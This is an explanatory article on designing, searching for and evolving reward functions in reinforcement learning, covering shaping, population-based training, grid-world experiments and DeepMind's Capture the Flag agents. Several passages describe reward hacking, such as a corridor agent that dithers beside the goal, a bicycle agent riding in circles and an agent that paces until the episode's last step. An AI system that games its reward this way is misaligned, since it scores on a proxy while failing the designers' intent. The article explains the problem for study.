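# Evolving and Meta-Learning Reward Functions

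## Rewards, shaping and the two nested loops

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts toward behaviour that collects more of it. People normally write the rule that turns events into rewards, and they find it hard to write well. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% said they designed rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

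Some researchers have therefore used a second program to search for a reward. It proposes a reward, trains an agent on it, evaluates the agent with a separate score, and uses the result to decide which reward to try next. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes the idea in general form and tests it on simulated creatures looking for food and water on a small grid. DeepMind later applied it to agents playing team games. Eureka, a system from NVIDIA and three American universities, uses a language model to write the rewards as code.

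### Basic terms

An agent is a learning system that acts in an environment. At each step it observes the state of the environment, picks an action, and receives a reward and the next observation. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor.

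The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on has the discounted return

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the value of a policy is the return it collects on average from a given starting state. The optimal policy has the highest value. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later is worth 90% as much, and a reward fifty steps later is worth about half of one percent. Discounting also keeps the total finite for an agent that goes on collecting rewards forever.

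Most learning algorithms pass information about reward backward through time. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate of the return for every state-action pair. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate a little toward the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Until an agent receives a reward, it has no reward information to pass back.

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, which makes it hard to learn from. For example, the twenty two-handed manipulation tasks on which Ma and colleagues tested Eureka score 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and an untrained agent moving at random may never succeed. A dense reward gives some signal at most steps. When the real reward is rare, designers often add a shaping reward, which is an extra, more frequent reward for apparent progress. The training reward, also called the internal, intrinsic or shaped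 reward, is whatever the agent learns from, including any shaping.

### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues state the search for a training reward formally, adapting a definition from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A reward design problem has four parts:

P = ⟨M, ℛ, 𝒜, F⟩

The world model M consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities, without rewards. ℛ is the space of reward functions being searched. The learning algorithm 𝒜 takes a reward function R from ℛ and returns 𝒜(R), the policy it learns in M using that reward. The fitness function F assigns each policy a single number. The problem is to find the R in ℛ that maximizes F(𝒜(R)). The designer can evaluate F by running a policy and observing its score, and doesn't need a formula for it.

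Singh and colleagues describe two nested searches. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which holds the training reward fixed and searches for a policy that collects a lot of it. The slower outer loop searches for a good training reward and scores each candidate by the fitness of the policy the inner loop produces. Fitness plays no part in the agent's own learning unless the designer also includes it in the training reward. The nesting makes the method computationally demanding, since in its plain form every candidate reward requires at least one full training run.

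Because the problem includes the learning algorithm 𝒜, the best reward depends on that algorithm as well as on the world and the fitness function. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently under different settings of the same algorithm.

What the fitness function looks at matters too. In Eureka's definition F scores a policy. In the version of Singh and colleagues it scores the agent's whole lifetime, including the clumsy early part, averaged over a range of environments:

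r* = the r in ℛ that maximizes E[F(h)]

where h is the history that the agent produces while it learns from reward r in a randomly drawn environment. Two rewards that lead to the same final policy, one quickly and one slowly, tie under Eureka's definition. Under the lifetime definition the quicker one wins.

Singh and colleagues also require ℛ to contain the reward that gives the agent its fitness directly, so the best reward in ℛ never does worse than that one in expected fitness. The best reward can do strictly better when the agent's planning or learning is limited, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

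### An example: the agent that dithers

A corridor with a goal at one end can illustrate both loops. The agent starts three steps from the goal and can move toward or away from it at each step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The designer adds a shaping reward of w for each step toward the goal and 0 for each step away. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose the agent walks straight to the goal. It earns w three times, discounted by 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the final step also brings the goal reward, discounted by 0.81. The return is

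w + 0.9w + 0.81w + 0.81 = 2.71w + 0.81.

Suppose the agent takes two steps, stops next to the goal, and then steps back and forth forever. The first two steps earn w + 0.9w = 1.9w. After that, every second step is toward the goal and earns w, discounted by 0.9³, 0.9⁵, 0.9⁷ and so on. These later rewards add up to 0.729w / (1 − 0.81), or about 3.84w. The return is therefore about 5.74w, even though the agent never reaches the goal.

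Dithering beats arriving as soon as 5.74w exceeds 2.71w + 0.81, which happens at w ≈ 0.268.

| Weight w | Return from walking straight to the goal | Return from dithering | Best policy | Reaches the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.08 | 0.57 | walk straight | yes |
| 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.15 | walk straight | yes |
| 0.25 | 1.49 | 1.43 | walk straight | yes |
| 0.30 | 1.62 | 1.72 | dither | no |
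| 0.50 | 2.17 | 2.87 | dither | no |

An outer loop can find this boundary without the algebra, using only a fitness score that is 1 if the trained agent reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. The outer loop tries several weights, runs the inner loop on each, and discards the weights above 0.268 because the agents they produce score 0.

All weights below 0.268 get the same fitness score of 1, so the outer loop can't distinguish 0.2 from 0.05, even if the agent learns much faster with one of them. To do so, it would also have to score learning speed, as the lifetime definition does. The sharp boundary at 0.268 also assumes that the inner loop finds the best policy for each reward. A half-trained agent with a weight of 0.3 might still reach the goal by chance and pass.

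In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported training an agent to ride a bicycle toward a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, likewise warn that naively written rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour and make performance erratic unless someone tunes them.

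### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

One kind of shaping reward cannot cause dithering. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed assigning to every state s a number Φ(s), which they called its potential, and paying the agent for changes in potential. The shaping reward for a move from state s to state s′ is

f(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that a shaping reward of this form does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potential function the designer chooses.

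In the corridor, let the potential be −k times the distance to the goal, for some positive k. The start has potential −3k and the goal 0. With γ at 0.9, the first step toward the goal gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−2k) + 3k = 1.2k. The second gets 1.1k and the third gets k. A step back from the square beside the goal had zero reward in the original scheme but now gets 0.9 × (−2k) + k = −0.8k.

The agent that walks straight to the goal collects extra reward of

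1.2k + 0.9 × 1.1k + 0.81 × k = 3k.

The dithering agent collects 1.2k + 0.99k = 2.19k on its way to the square beside the goal. On each round trip from there, it loses 0.8k and then gains 1.1k one step later, which is worth 0.99k after discounting, for a net gain of 0.19k at the start of the trip. The first round trip starts two steps into the episode, so its net gain is multiplied by 0.81. Each later trip counts 0.81 times as much as the one before, and together the trips add 0.81k, so the total is again 3k.

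This is no coincidence of the two routes. Written out for any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes, because γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is 3k in the corridor, and the agent does not choose the starting state s₀. The goal must have potential 0 here because the episode ends there and no later term can cancel the goal's term.

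Walking straight to the goal is now worth 0.81 + 3k and dithering is worth 3k, so the gap stays at 0.81 however large k is. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping is also nearly optimal without it. This matters in practice because learning rarely ends at the exact optimum.

Potential-based shaping can still make learning easier. Klassen's slides describe the ideal case, in which the potential of each state equals its value under the optimal policy. In the corridor those values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 at three, two and one steps from the goal. Every correct step then gives a total reward of exactly 0, and a step back from the square beside the goal immediately gives −0.19, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential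 is a guess. For a grid in which moves succeed with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling by a positive constant may make a suboptimal policy look best. The weight w in the corridor is not potential-based, yet it does no harm below 0.268. Above that it is no longer safe, and the designer can find this threshold only by calculation or experiment.

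The rewards that outer loops search over usually lack the potential-based form. One of Eureka's rewards, for turning an object in a simulated robot hand, adds 0.5 times a term for the object's rotation to 0.3 times a term for how close the fingertips are to it, and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty on the object's angular velocity. The hand receives these amounts at every step it stays in a state. They don't cancel over an episode as potential-based terms do, so the reward can change which policy is best.

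*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists invariance, meaning that the designed reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, among the properties a designer should want. A search that drops this requirement can consider more rewards, including some that help limited agents get higher fitness scores, but it loses the theorem's guarantee. It must then rely on the fitness measurement, which covers only the training runs and environments that the outer loop tried.

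### Population-based training

In the corridor, an outer loop that tries five weights one after another must train five agents from scratch. That is often too slow for a large neural network, where a single run can last weeks. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to run both loops at once. The method is meant for hyperparameters in general, which are settings, such as the size of each update, that control how a network learns but are not themselves learned. The weights in a training reward are hyperparameters too.

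Population-based training (PBT) starts a group of agents in parallel, each with its own network and its own randomly drawn settings. Then it repeats a cycle:

1. Train. Each agent learns by ordinary gradient steps, small adjustments to its network, under its current settings.
2. Compare. From time to time the system measures each agent on the score that the designers care about.
3. Copy. An agent that is doing badly discards its own network and settings and takes over those of a better one.
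4. Perturb. The copying agent changes the copied settings at random, or draws new ones, and goes back to training.

At the end, the designers keep the agent with the highest score. The agents do not have to wait for one another, and the process takes no more wall-clock time than a single training run. Jaderberg and colleagues contrast this with two older approaches. Parallel search trains many agents with different fixed settings and keeps the best, which wastes computation on poor settings. Sequential search uses the result of each full run to choose the settings for the next, which uses less computation but is slow.

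PBT makes the same separation as the reward design problem. The score in the second step can differ from the quantity the network maximizes in the first, though Jaderberg and colleagues say the two should correlate.

They illustrate this with a toy problem. The true score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), but the learner does not know this formula and can only maximize a substitute, 1.2 − (h₁a² + h₂b²), where h₁ and h₂ are settings. Both a and b start at 0.9. With h set to (1, 0), the learner drives a to zero and leaves b unchanged, and with (0, 1) it does the reverse. Either way, it stalls at a true score of about 0.4, while the maximum is 1.2. If a learner has already driven a to zero, a random change that makes h₂ positive lets it start reducing b while keeping a at zero, which a fresh run with fixed settings cannot do.

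If four agents train in the corridor with w at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the last two eventually dither and score 0. They then copy the first two and perturb the weights by, say, 20% up or down. A weight of 0.2 might become 0.24 and, a cycle later, 0.288, which is high enough to cause dithering. The agent that inherits this weight also inherits a policy that walks to the goal, and it will keep reaching the goal until enough training on the new reward has taught it to dither. If the system compares agents before then, it will score the new weight on behaviour learned under the old one. As a general safeguard, Jaderberg and colleagues make an agent eligible for copying only after enough steps since its last change for significant learning to have taken place.

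They describe the method as inherently greedy because it selects on current performance. It also produces a schedule of settings that change during training. When the settings are reward weights, the final weights are only the last step in that schedule, and a new agent trained from scratch on them alone may not perform as well.

### Two gaps

The corridor example has so far involved two quantities, the training reward and the fitness. A third is the designer's intent, meaning what the people running the system want. The training reward can differ from the fitness, and the fitness can differ from the intent. An outer loop acts only on the first of these gaps.

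A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something else. The training reward is a proxy for fitness, and fitness is a proxy for intent. Reward hacking means scoring high on a proxy without achieving what it stands for. With w at 0.5, the dithering agent gets a training reward of 2.87 but a fitness of 0, so it hacks the training reward. The outer loop detects this because it measures fitness.

A small change to the corridor creates the second gap. Suppose each episode is limited to 101 steps and the agent observes how many steps are left. With any weight above 0.268, the best policy is now to pace beside the goal until the last step and then walk in, collecting the shaping reward throughout the episode and the goal reward at the end. The outer loop gives this agent a perfect score because the fitness function measures only whether it reached the goal. If the designer also wanted the agent to arrive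 promptly, the outer loop cannot select for that. A designer who notices the problem can add a penalty for delay to the fitness function, but any other omission would still have to be discovered in the same way.

Much of the literature uses terms that don't distinguish the fitness function from the designer's intent. Sorg and colleagues represent the designer's goals by an "objective reward function" and ask whether the agent's internal reward should differ from it. Ma and colleagues call their fitness function the ground truth. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, write that the extrinsic reward, which defines the task, captures the designer's preferences. They also warn that even a minor mismatch between a hand-written reward and the intended goal can have unintended and sometimes catastrophic consequences. The same warning applies to the fitness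 function, which people still write by hand in most of these systems.

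## Evolved rewards in small simulated worlds

An outer loop can work without a hand-written fitness function. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They filled a simulated world with organisms, some able to adapt and some not, and let them live, breed and die. Organisms that bred passed on their genes, and there was no separate fitness score.

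Evolution set the starting weights of two neural networks in each learning organism. The action network chose what to do, and the evaluation network rated how good the organism's situation was. During its life, the organism kept the evaluation network fixed and adjusted the action network toward behaviour that improved the rating. It therefore inherited its goals and a rough idea of how to reach them. Singh and colleagues describe the experiment as evolving secondary rewards, because the organisms were born with predictors of reward that a reinforcement-learning agent would normally have to learn.

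Populations that combined evolution and learning survived to the end of the simulation more successfully than those with only one of the two. Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far past the original time limit, and it did well for a long time before dying out. A single run can't show how common this is, but the design has a plausible weakness. Selection acts on an evaluation network only through the behaviour it teaches. If organisms already inherit good actions, those with a faulty evaluation network may survive for a while, and faults can build up.

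Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, returned to small simulated worlds, arguing that fixed rewards limit how far an agent can adapt. Bailey's method, RULE, keeps updating the rewards in a simplified ecosystem as the simulation runs.

### Hungry and thirsty agents

It's hard to judge how good any one reward is when survival is the only score. Singh and colleagues instead defined a fitness function and built worlds small enough to test every reward on a long list.

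The first world is a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and neither moves during an agent's life. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one time step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but eating fails when the agent is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the agent can't stay at the food and eat indefinitely.

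A candidate reward assigns one number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such rewards. They scored each one as follows:

1. Draw an environment at random, which fixes the corners that hold food and water.
2. Start a Q-learning agent with value estimates close to zero and let it live for 75,000 steps on the candidate reward.
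3. Add up its fitness over the whole life.
4. Repeat for many environments and take the average.
5. Do all of this for a range of learning rates and exploration rates, and keep the best average as the reward's score.

The last step gives each reward learning settings that suit it, so a low score is less likely to result from a badly tuned agent.

The obvious reward copies the fitness function by paying something for not being hungry and nothing otherwise. It did very poorly. A looser version, which can choose any two numbers for "not hungry" and "hungry", did better, and many rewards that also took account of thirst did better still. The best of all paid these amounts:

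| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

One of the two effects here comes from the small negative reward for hungry steps. If an agent's estimates start near zero, each action it tries turns out slightly worse than expected, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest reward did so badly because it can't go negative. In a world like this, adding a constant to every reward changes how the agent explores but not which behaviour is best.

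The second effect is that a hungry agent receives 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, so it can spare the hungry agent up to about 0.4 in penalties, starting at once. Without this penalty, the agent has to learn the value of water from meals that come only after a long walk. Every reward that beat the best reward ignoring thirst had a positive thirst penalty, and performance peaked sharply at 0.04. With much larger penalties, agents were free of thirst for far more of their lives but ate too seldom. Because only a narrow range of penalties works well, a reward can fit its test conditions too closely, and researchers returned to this world in 2023 to study that problem.

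The agents learned to walk back and forth between food and water. The reward encoded the fact that drinking helps, which was true in every environment, but each agent had to learn where its own water was.

### Playing with boxes

The second world has the same grid, with a closed box in each of two corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes, so the agent must eat immediately. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals.

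This time the reward could depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes, and Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 versions. They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition there was food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the step condition the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. Singh and colleagues give the winning numbers in their 2010 follow-up, next to the best reward that looked only at whether the agent had just eaten:

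| State of the agent and boxes | Constant: best reward | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best reward | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
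| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions the best reward function favours the half-open state, so the agent is rewarded for opening a box even when it doesn't eat. In the step condition, agents with this reward spent the hungry first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared at step 10,000, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and they ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the fitness-based reward had to learn all of this after the food arrived.

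The best reward function also gives more reward for eating when both boxes are open. An open box stays open for ten steps on average, which is longer than the trip to the other box, so an agent does better by moving between them. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed by one box and waited. With some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even longer but had too little time left to eat.

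### What an unlimited agent would gain

In both worlds the fitness function scored agents on meals, yet the best reward function also rewarded drinking or opening boxes. Sorg, Singh and Lewis attribute this to the agent's limits. An agent can choose only among the behaviours its memory, planning and learning let it reach. If pursuing the designer's goal directly makes it behave poorly, a different goal may make it behave better. The three researchers also conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different goal. That is close to true by definition, since an unlimited agent can already adopt whatever behaviour serves the designer best.

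Sorg and colleagues tested the idea by varying only the fixed number of steps the agent plans ahead. Their world is a 3 by 3 grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent sees the whole grid, including the worm, but from the worst position it must plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm.

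They compared two rewards at each planning depth. One was the designer's own reward of 1 for each worm. The other added a bonus of 1 − 1/c, which grows with c, the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The search chose how much weight to give each part.

At depth 0 the agent acted at random under either reward. At depth 8 and above the designer's reward was already optimal. At the depths in between, the recency bonus helped a great deal, because it led an agent that couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach the worm to search the corridors systematically instead of wandering. At some depths the bonus improved performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

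The gap was much larger when the agent could see less. In another version of the corridors, the agent sees the worm only when standing on it and keeps no record of which corridors it has checked. According to the 2010 article by Singh and colleagues, an agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in a life of 10,000 steps, while an agent acting at random ate about 60. The first agent had learned a faulty model of its world, kept expecting food where it had found some before, and got stuck. With the best reward, which gave the recency bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, the agent ate about 409 worms.

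For this world, Sorg and colleagues also built an agent that remembers which corridor ends it has checked since its last meal. It ate 0.115 worms per step. The agent without memory, using the best reward function, ate 0.0745 per step, about 65% as many.

In two more worlds, the agent's model of its surroundings was wrong in one spot. In the first, a dark room covered two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. Under the designer's reward, the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. In the second, a large fan blew the agent away from the worm, and the agent kept trying to push through. The search could now use two other features, the model's recent prediction error and a bonus for rarely tried actions. The best rewards penalized prediction errors heavily, and the agent learned to go the long way round.

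| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Same weights, rounded | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best possible while avoiding the dark room, or optimal with the fan | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

A reward found in one world worked almost as well in the other, and so did the rounded version with weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05. Unlike the thirst penalty, this reward didn't need precise numbers. Sorg and colleagues call the result a small and preliminary illustration, and in both worlds the agent benefited from the same strategy of avoiding the place it can't model.

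A fifth test used a world that the researchers had not built themselves, the acrobot, a two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip above a line. The agent represents the arm's position at a chosen resolution, and its score is the number of steps it needs to complete 50 attempts. A reward of roughly −0.1 plus the height of the tip beat the usual penalty per step at every resolution but the coarsest. A better reward sometimes improved the score more than a finer resolution did.

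These results also explain why potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, isn't enough here. Singh and colleagues (2010) point out that the influence of such shaping fades as learning goes on, but the forgetful agent in the corridors needs to keep exploring for its whole life. The policy that is optimal under its faulty model is the one that gets it stuck, so a reward that preserves that policy can't help. In the boxes world, Q-learning would eventually find a good policy under the plain fitness-based reward, but the agents die before then, and even a long-lived agent misses food while it learns.

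The experiments show that better rewards exist for these limited agents, but not how often a designer would find one. The researchers designed most of the worlds to expose a particular limit, chose reward features they expected to help with it, and gave the search as much computation as it needed. In a follow-up, *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call these earlier results "weak mitigation" of limited resources. The results show that an agent does better with a good reward than with the designer's own, but they don't account for the resources used to find that reward, which a designer might have spent on a more capable agent. The follow-up therefore nests the search for a good policy inside the search for a good reward, so that both draw on the same limited resources.

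### Evolving expressions and programs

Trying every candidate reward soon becomes impractical. The boxes reward has seven entries, so ten possible values for each would give ten million candidates. Singh and colleagues reduced this to 54,000 by picking values that had worked in earlier trials. Zheng and colleagues attribute the simplicity of the rewards found in this early work to the inefficiency of exhaustive search. One alternative is to follow a gradient, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis do in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, and another is to evolve the reward formula itself.

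Genetic programming keeps a population of small programs and breeds the ones that do best. In its classic form each program is a tree. The leaves are constants or things the agent can observe, such as its position or whether it is thirsty, and the inner nodes combine them with operations such as addition, multiplication and "if". To get the reward for a state, the system evaluates the tree on that state. The hungry half of the winning reward in the hungry-thirsty world, for example, could be the tree

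if thirsty then −0.05 else −0.01.

Trees whose agents reach higher lifetime fitness are more likely to become parents. Crossover makes a child by replacing a branch of one parent with a branch of another, so the thirst test above could end up inside a larger formula that also deals with eating. Mutation swaps a branch for a random new one, which might change −0.05 to −0.2 or replace the thirst test with a test of position. Since the locations of food and water vary between environments, a reward that favoured one corner would help in some and hurt in others, and selection would tend to remove it.

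PushGP, a genetic programming system that evolves programs in the Push language, has searched for rewards in the hungry-thirsty world. Push programs are nested lists of instructions that work on stacks of values, but PushGP uses the same cycle of scoring, selecting and varying. The experiment compared the evolved rewards with the fitness-based reward and with the best reward from the exhaustive search, and early results suggested that PushGP could search the space efficiently. However, the exhaustive search tried only 3,240 candidates from a coarse list, so its best reward is a modest standard for evolved formulas, which can use numbers that the list left out.

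In 2020 Alet and colleagues searched for whole curiosity programs, which use an agent's experience to compute an extra reward for exploring. The search assembled programs from neural networks, memory buffers, nearest-neighbour lookups and loss functions. It found two new programs that matched or outperformed published hand-designed ones in tasks ranging from navigating a grid from images to controlling a simulated lunar lander and hopping robot.

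### Reward weights that change during training

All the rewards so far are rules that stay the same for the agent's whole life. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evolved a schedule that changes the mixture as training proceeds. The task reward is always present at full strength. To it the system adds three signals, multiplied by 0.003 and by weights that vary over time:

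- agency, which pays 1 whenever the agent's action changes its position, direction or what it carries
- novelty, which pays 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state
- reactivity, which pays more the closer the agent is to the goal

Each weight follows a line through five points spread over training, so 15 numbers define a schedule. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for good schedules. CMA-ES and xNES keep a probability distribution over schedules and shift it toward those that score well. DE and L-SHADE build new schedules from the differences between existing ones. Each search began with 12 schedules and ran for up to 15 generations. One agent was trained from scratch with each schedule, and the schedule's fitness was that agent's average score over 50 test episodes, counting only the task reward. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten agents on the best schedule from each search, each with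 a different random seed.

The two tasks were grid puzzles that pay only on success. In DoorKey the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a square. In KeyCorridor it goes through three rooms, unlocks a door with a key and picks up a ball. The average scores over ten seeds were:

| Training reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Schedule from CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
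| Schedule from xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Schedule from DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Schedule from L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| The same order reversed | 0 | 0.628 |

On DoorKey, the evolved schedules clearly beat the three handwritten schedules, but their advantage over the plain task reward is much less certain. The best schedule led the task reward by 0.076 on DoorKey, about one and a half standard errors with ten seeds per condition. On KeyCorridor, the lead of 0.031 is smaller than one standard error. The paper reports no significance tests and says that ten seeds may be too few for them. The task-reward agents also used the shared training settings without a search of their own, while each evolved schedule was the best of up to 180 training runs.

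The KeyCorridor results also show the risk of scoring each schedule on a single training run with one random seed, as the search did. On that task, the best score came from the first batch of schedules, and later generations didn't improve on it. DE and L-SHADE settled on schedules that had done well with the search seed but scored zero on seven of the ten seeds in the second phase. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba suggests that these schedules' larger weights on the added signals made them specific to the search seed, on a task where the plain reward was already enough.

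The hand-written order of agency, novelty and reactivity copies a sequence that psychologists describe in infants and adolescents, but none of the searches reproduced it. On both tasks, all four schedules gave novelty the largest share at the start and then diverged. On DoorKey, three of them also gave novelty the largest share at the end, while the best one, from L-SHADE, shifted to reactivity in the last third of training.

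## Capture the Flag: agents that evolve their own reward weights

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's search trained a new agent from scratch for each schedule. DeepMind instead used population-based training (PBT) for agents that need hundreds of thousands of matches to learn a 3D video game from pixels. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the For The Win (FTW) agent, which learned to play Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. The journal Science published the work in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

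Two teams play for five minutes, and the team with more captures wins. To capture the flag, a player picks it up by touching it at the opponents' base, carries it home and touches its own team's flag, which must be at its base for the capture to count. Players can also tag opponents, which sends them back to their base after a delay. A flag carrier who gets tagged drops the flag. Any of the carrier's teammates can then pick it up, while an opponent who touches it immediately returns it to its base.

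DeepMind trained the agents in two-against-two games on randomly generated maps, so memorizing a layout did not help. Each agent saw only its own first-person view, an 84-by-84-pixel image updated 15 times a second, and responded with one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Teammates learned separately and could not send each other messages.

### Why winning alone taught the agents nothing

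A five-minute game lasts 4,500 agent steps. The simplest reward, given only on the last step, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Jaderberg and colleagues found that agents trained on this reward learned nothing. The researchers attribute this to the sparse and delayed signal, since an agent has to work out from a single number which of its thousands of actions helped.

The discount factor, 0.99 for every agent, makes this worse. A reward 450 steps (half a minute) ahead is worth about 1% of its undiscounted value. At the first step of the game, a win is discounted by a factor of 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. For most of the match, the result has almost no effect on the return the agent is learning to maximize.

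Untrained teams also produce few wins or losses to learn from. To score, an agent moving at random would have to find the other base, pick up the flag and carry it home while its own flag is safe. If neither team scores, the game is a draw, and the reward is 0 even at the last step.

Quake provides a denser signal by awarding points for events during play, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Some of DeepMind's comparison agents used these points directly as a shaping reward. The FTW agents received a signal for the same kinds of event, but each agent had its own reward weight for each event.

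### Thirteen events and two objectives

The table has one weight for each of 13 events. People fixed the sign of each weight before training, so good events started with a positive reward and bad events with a penalty. The last column gives the default Quake points.

| Event | Sign of starting weight | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent tags the agent while it carries the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent while it has no flag | − | 0 |
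| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent returns its team's flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| Agent tags an opponent who carries the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has no flag | + | 1 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
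| Opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

The Quake points include no penalties, so an agent that learns from them is not directly penalized when the other team scores, although conceding a capture can easily make it lose the match.

Jaderberg and colleagues write the inner loop's objective for an agent with policy π and weights w as

J_inner(π | w) = E[ Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ]

where ρₜ is the game event at step t and w(ρₜ) is the weight of that event. This is the expected discounted return, with the agent's own table supplying the rewards. The outer loop's objective is

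J_outer(w, φ) = P(the agent's team wins)

where φ stands for other settings, such as the learning rate, and the team plays with the policy that the inner loop produced from w and φ. Both objectives are averages over maps, teammates and opponents. In the terms of the reward design problem, each candidate in ℛ is a list of 13 numbers, and the fitness F is the chance of winning.

Unlike the number of meals in a grid world, this fitness depends on the other players. An agent that wins most of its matches early in training may lose most of them later with the same policy, because the rest of the population has improved.

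The starting weights came from the formula

w = ε × (sign of the event)

with ε drawn from a log-uniform distribution between 0.1 and 10. Under that distribution, ε is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10. Jaderberg and colleagues state that they sampled the weights independently for each agent. Their formula gives ε no index for the event, which suggests one draw per agent. If so, an agent began with 13 weights of equal size, and the starting rewards of two agents differed only in scale. Scale alone doesn't change which policy is best, as Ng and colleagues showed, but it does change how strongly the rewards count against the other terms in the learning rule.

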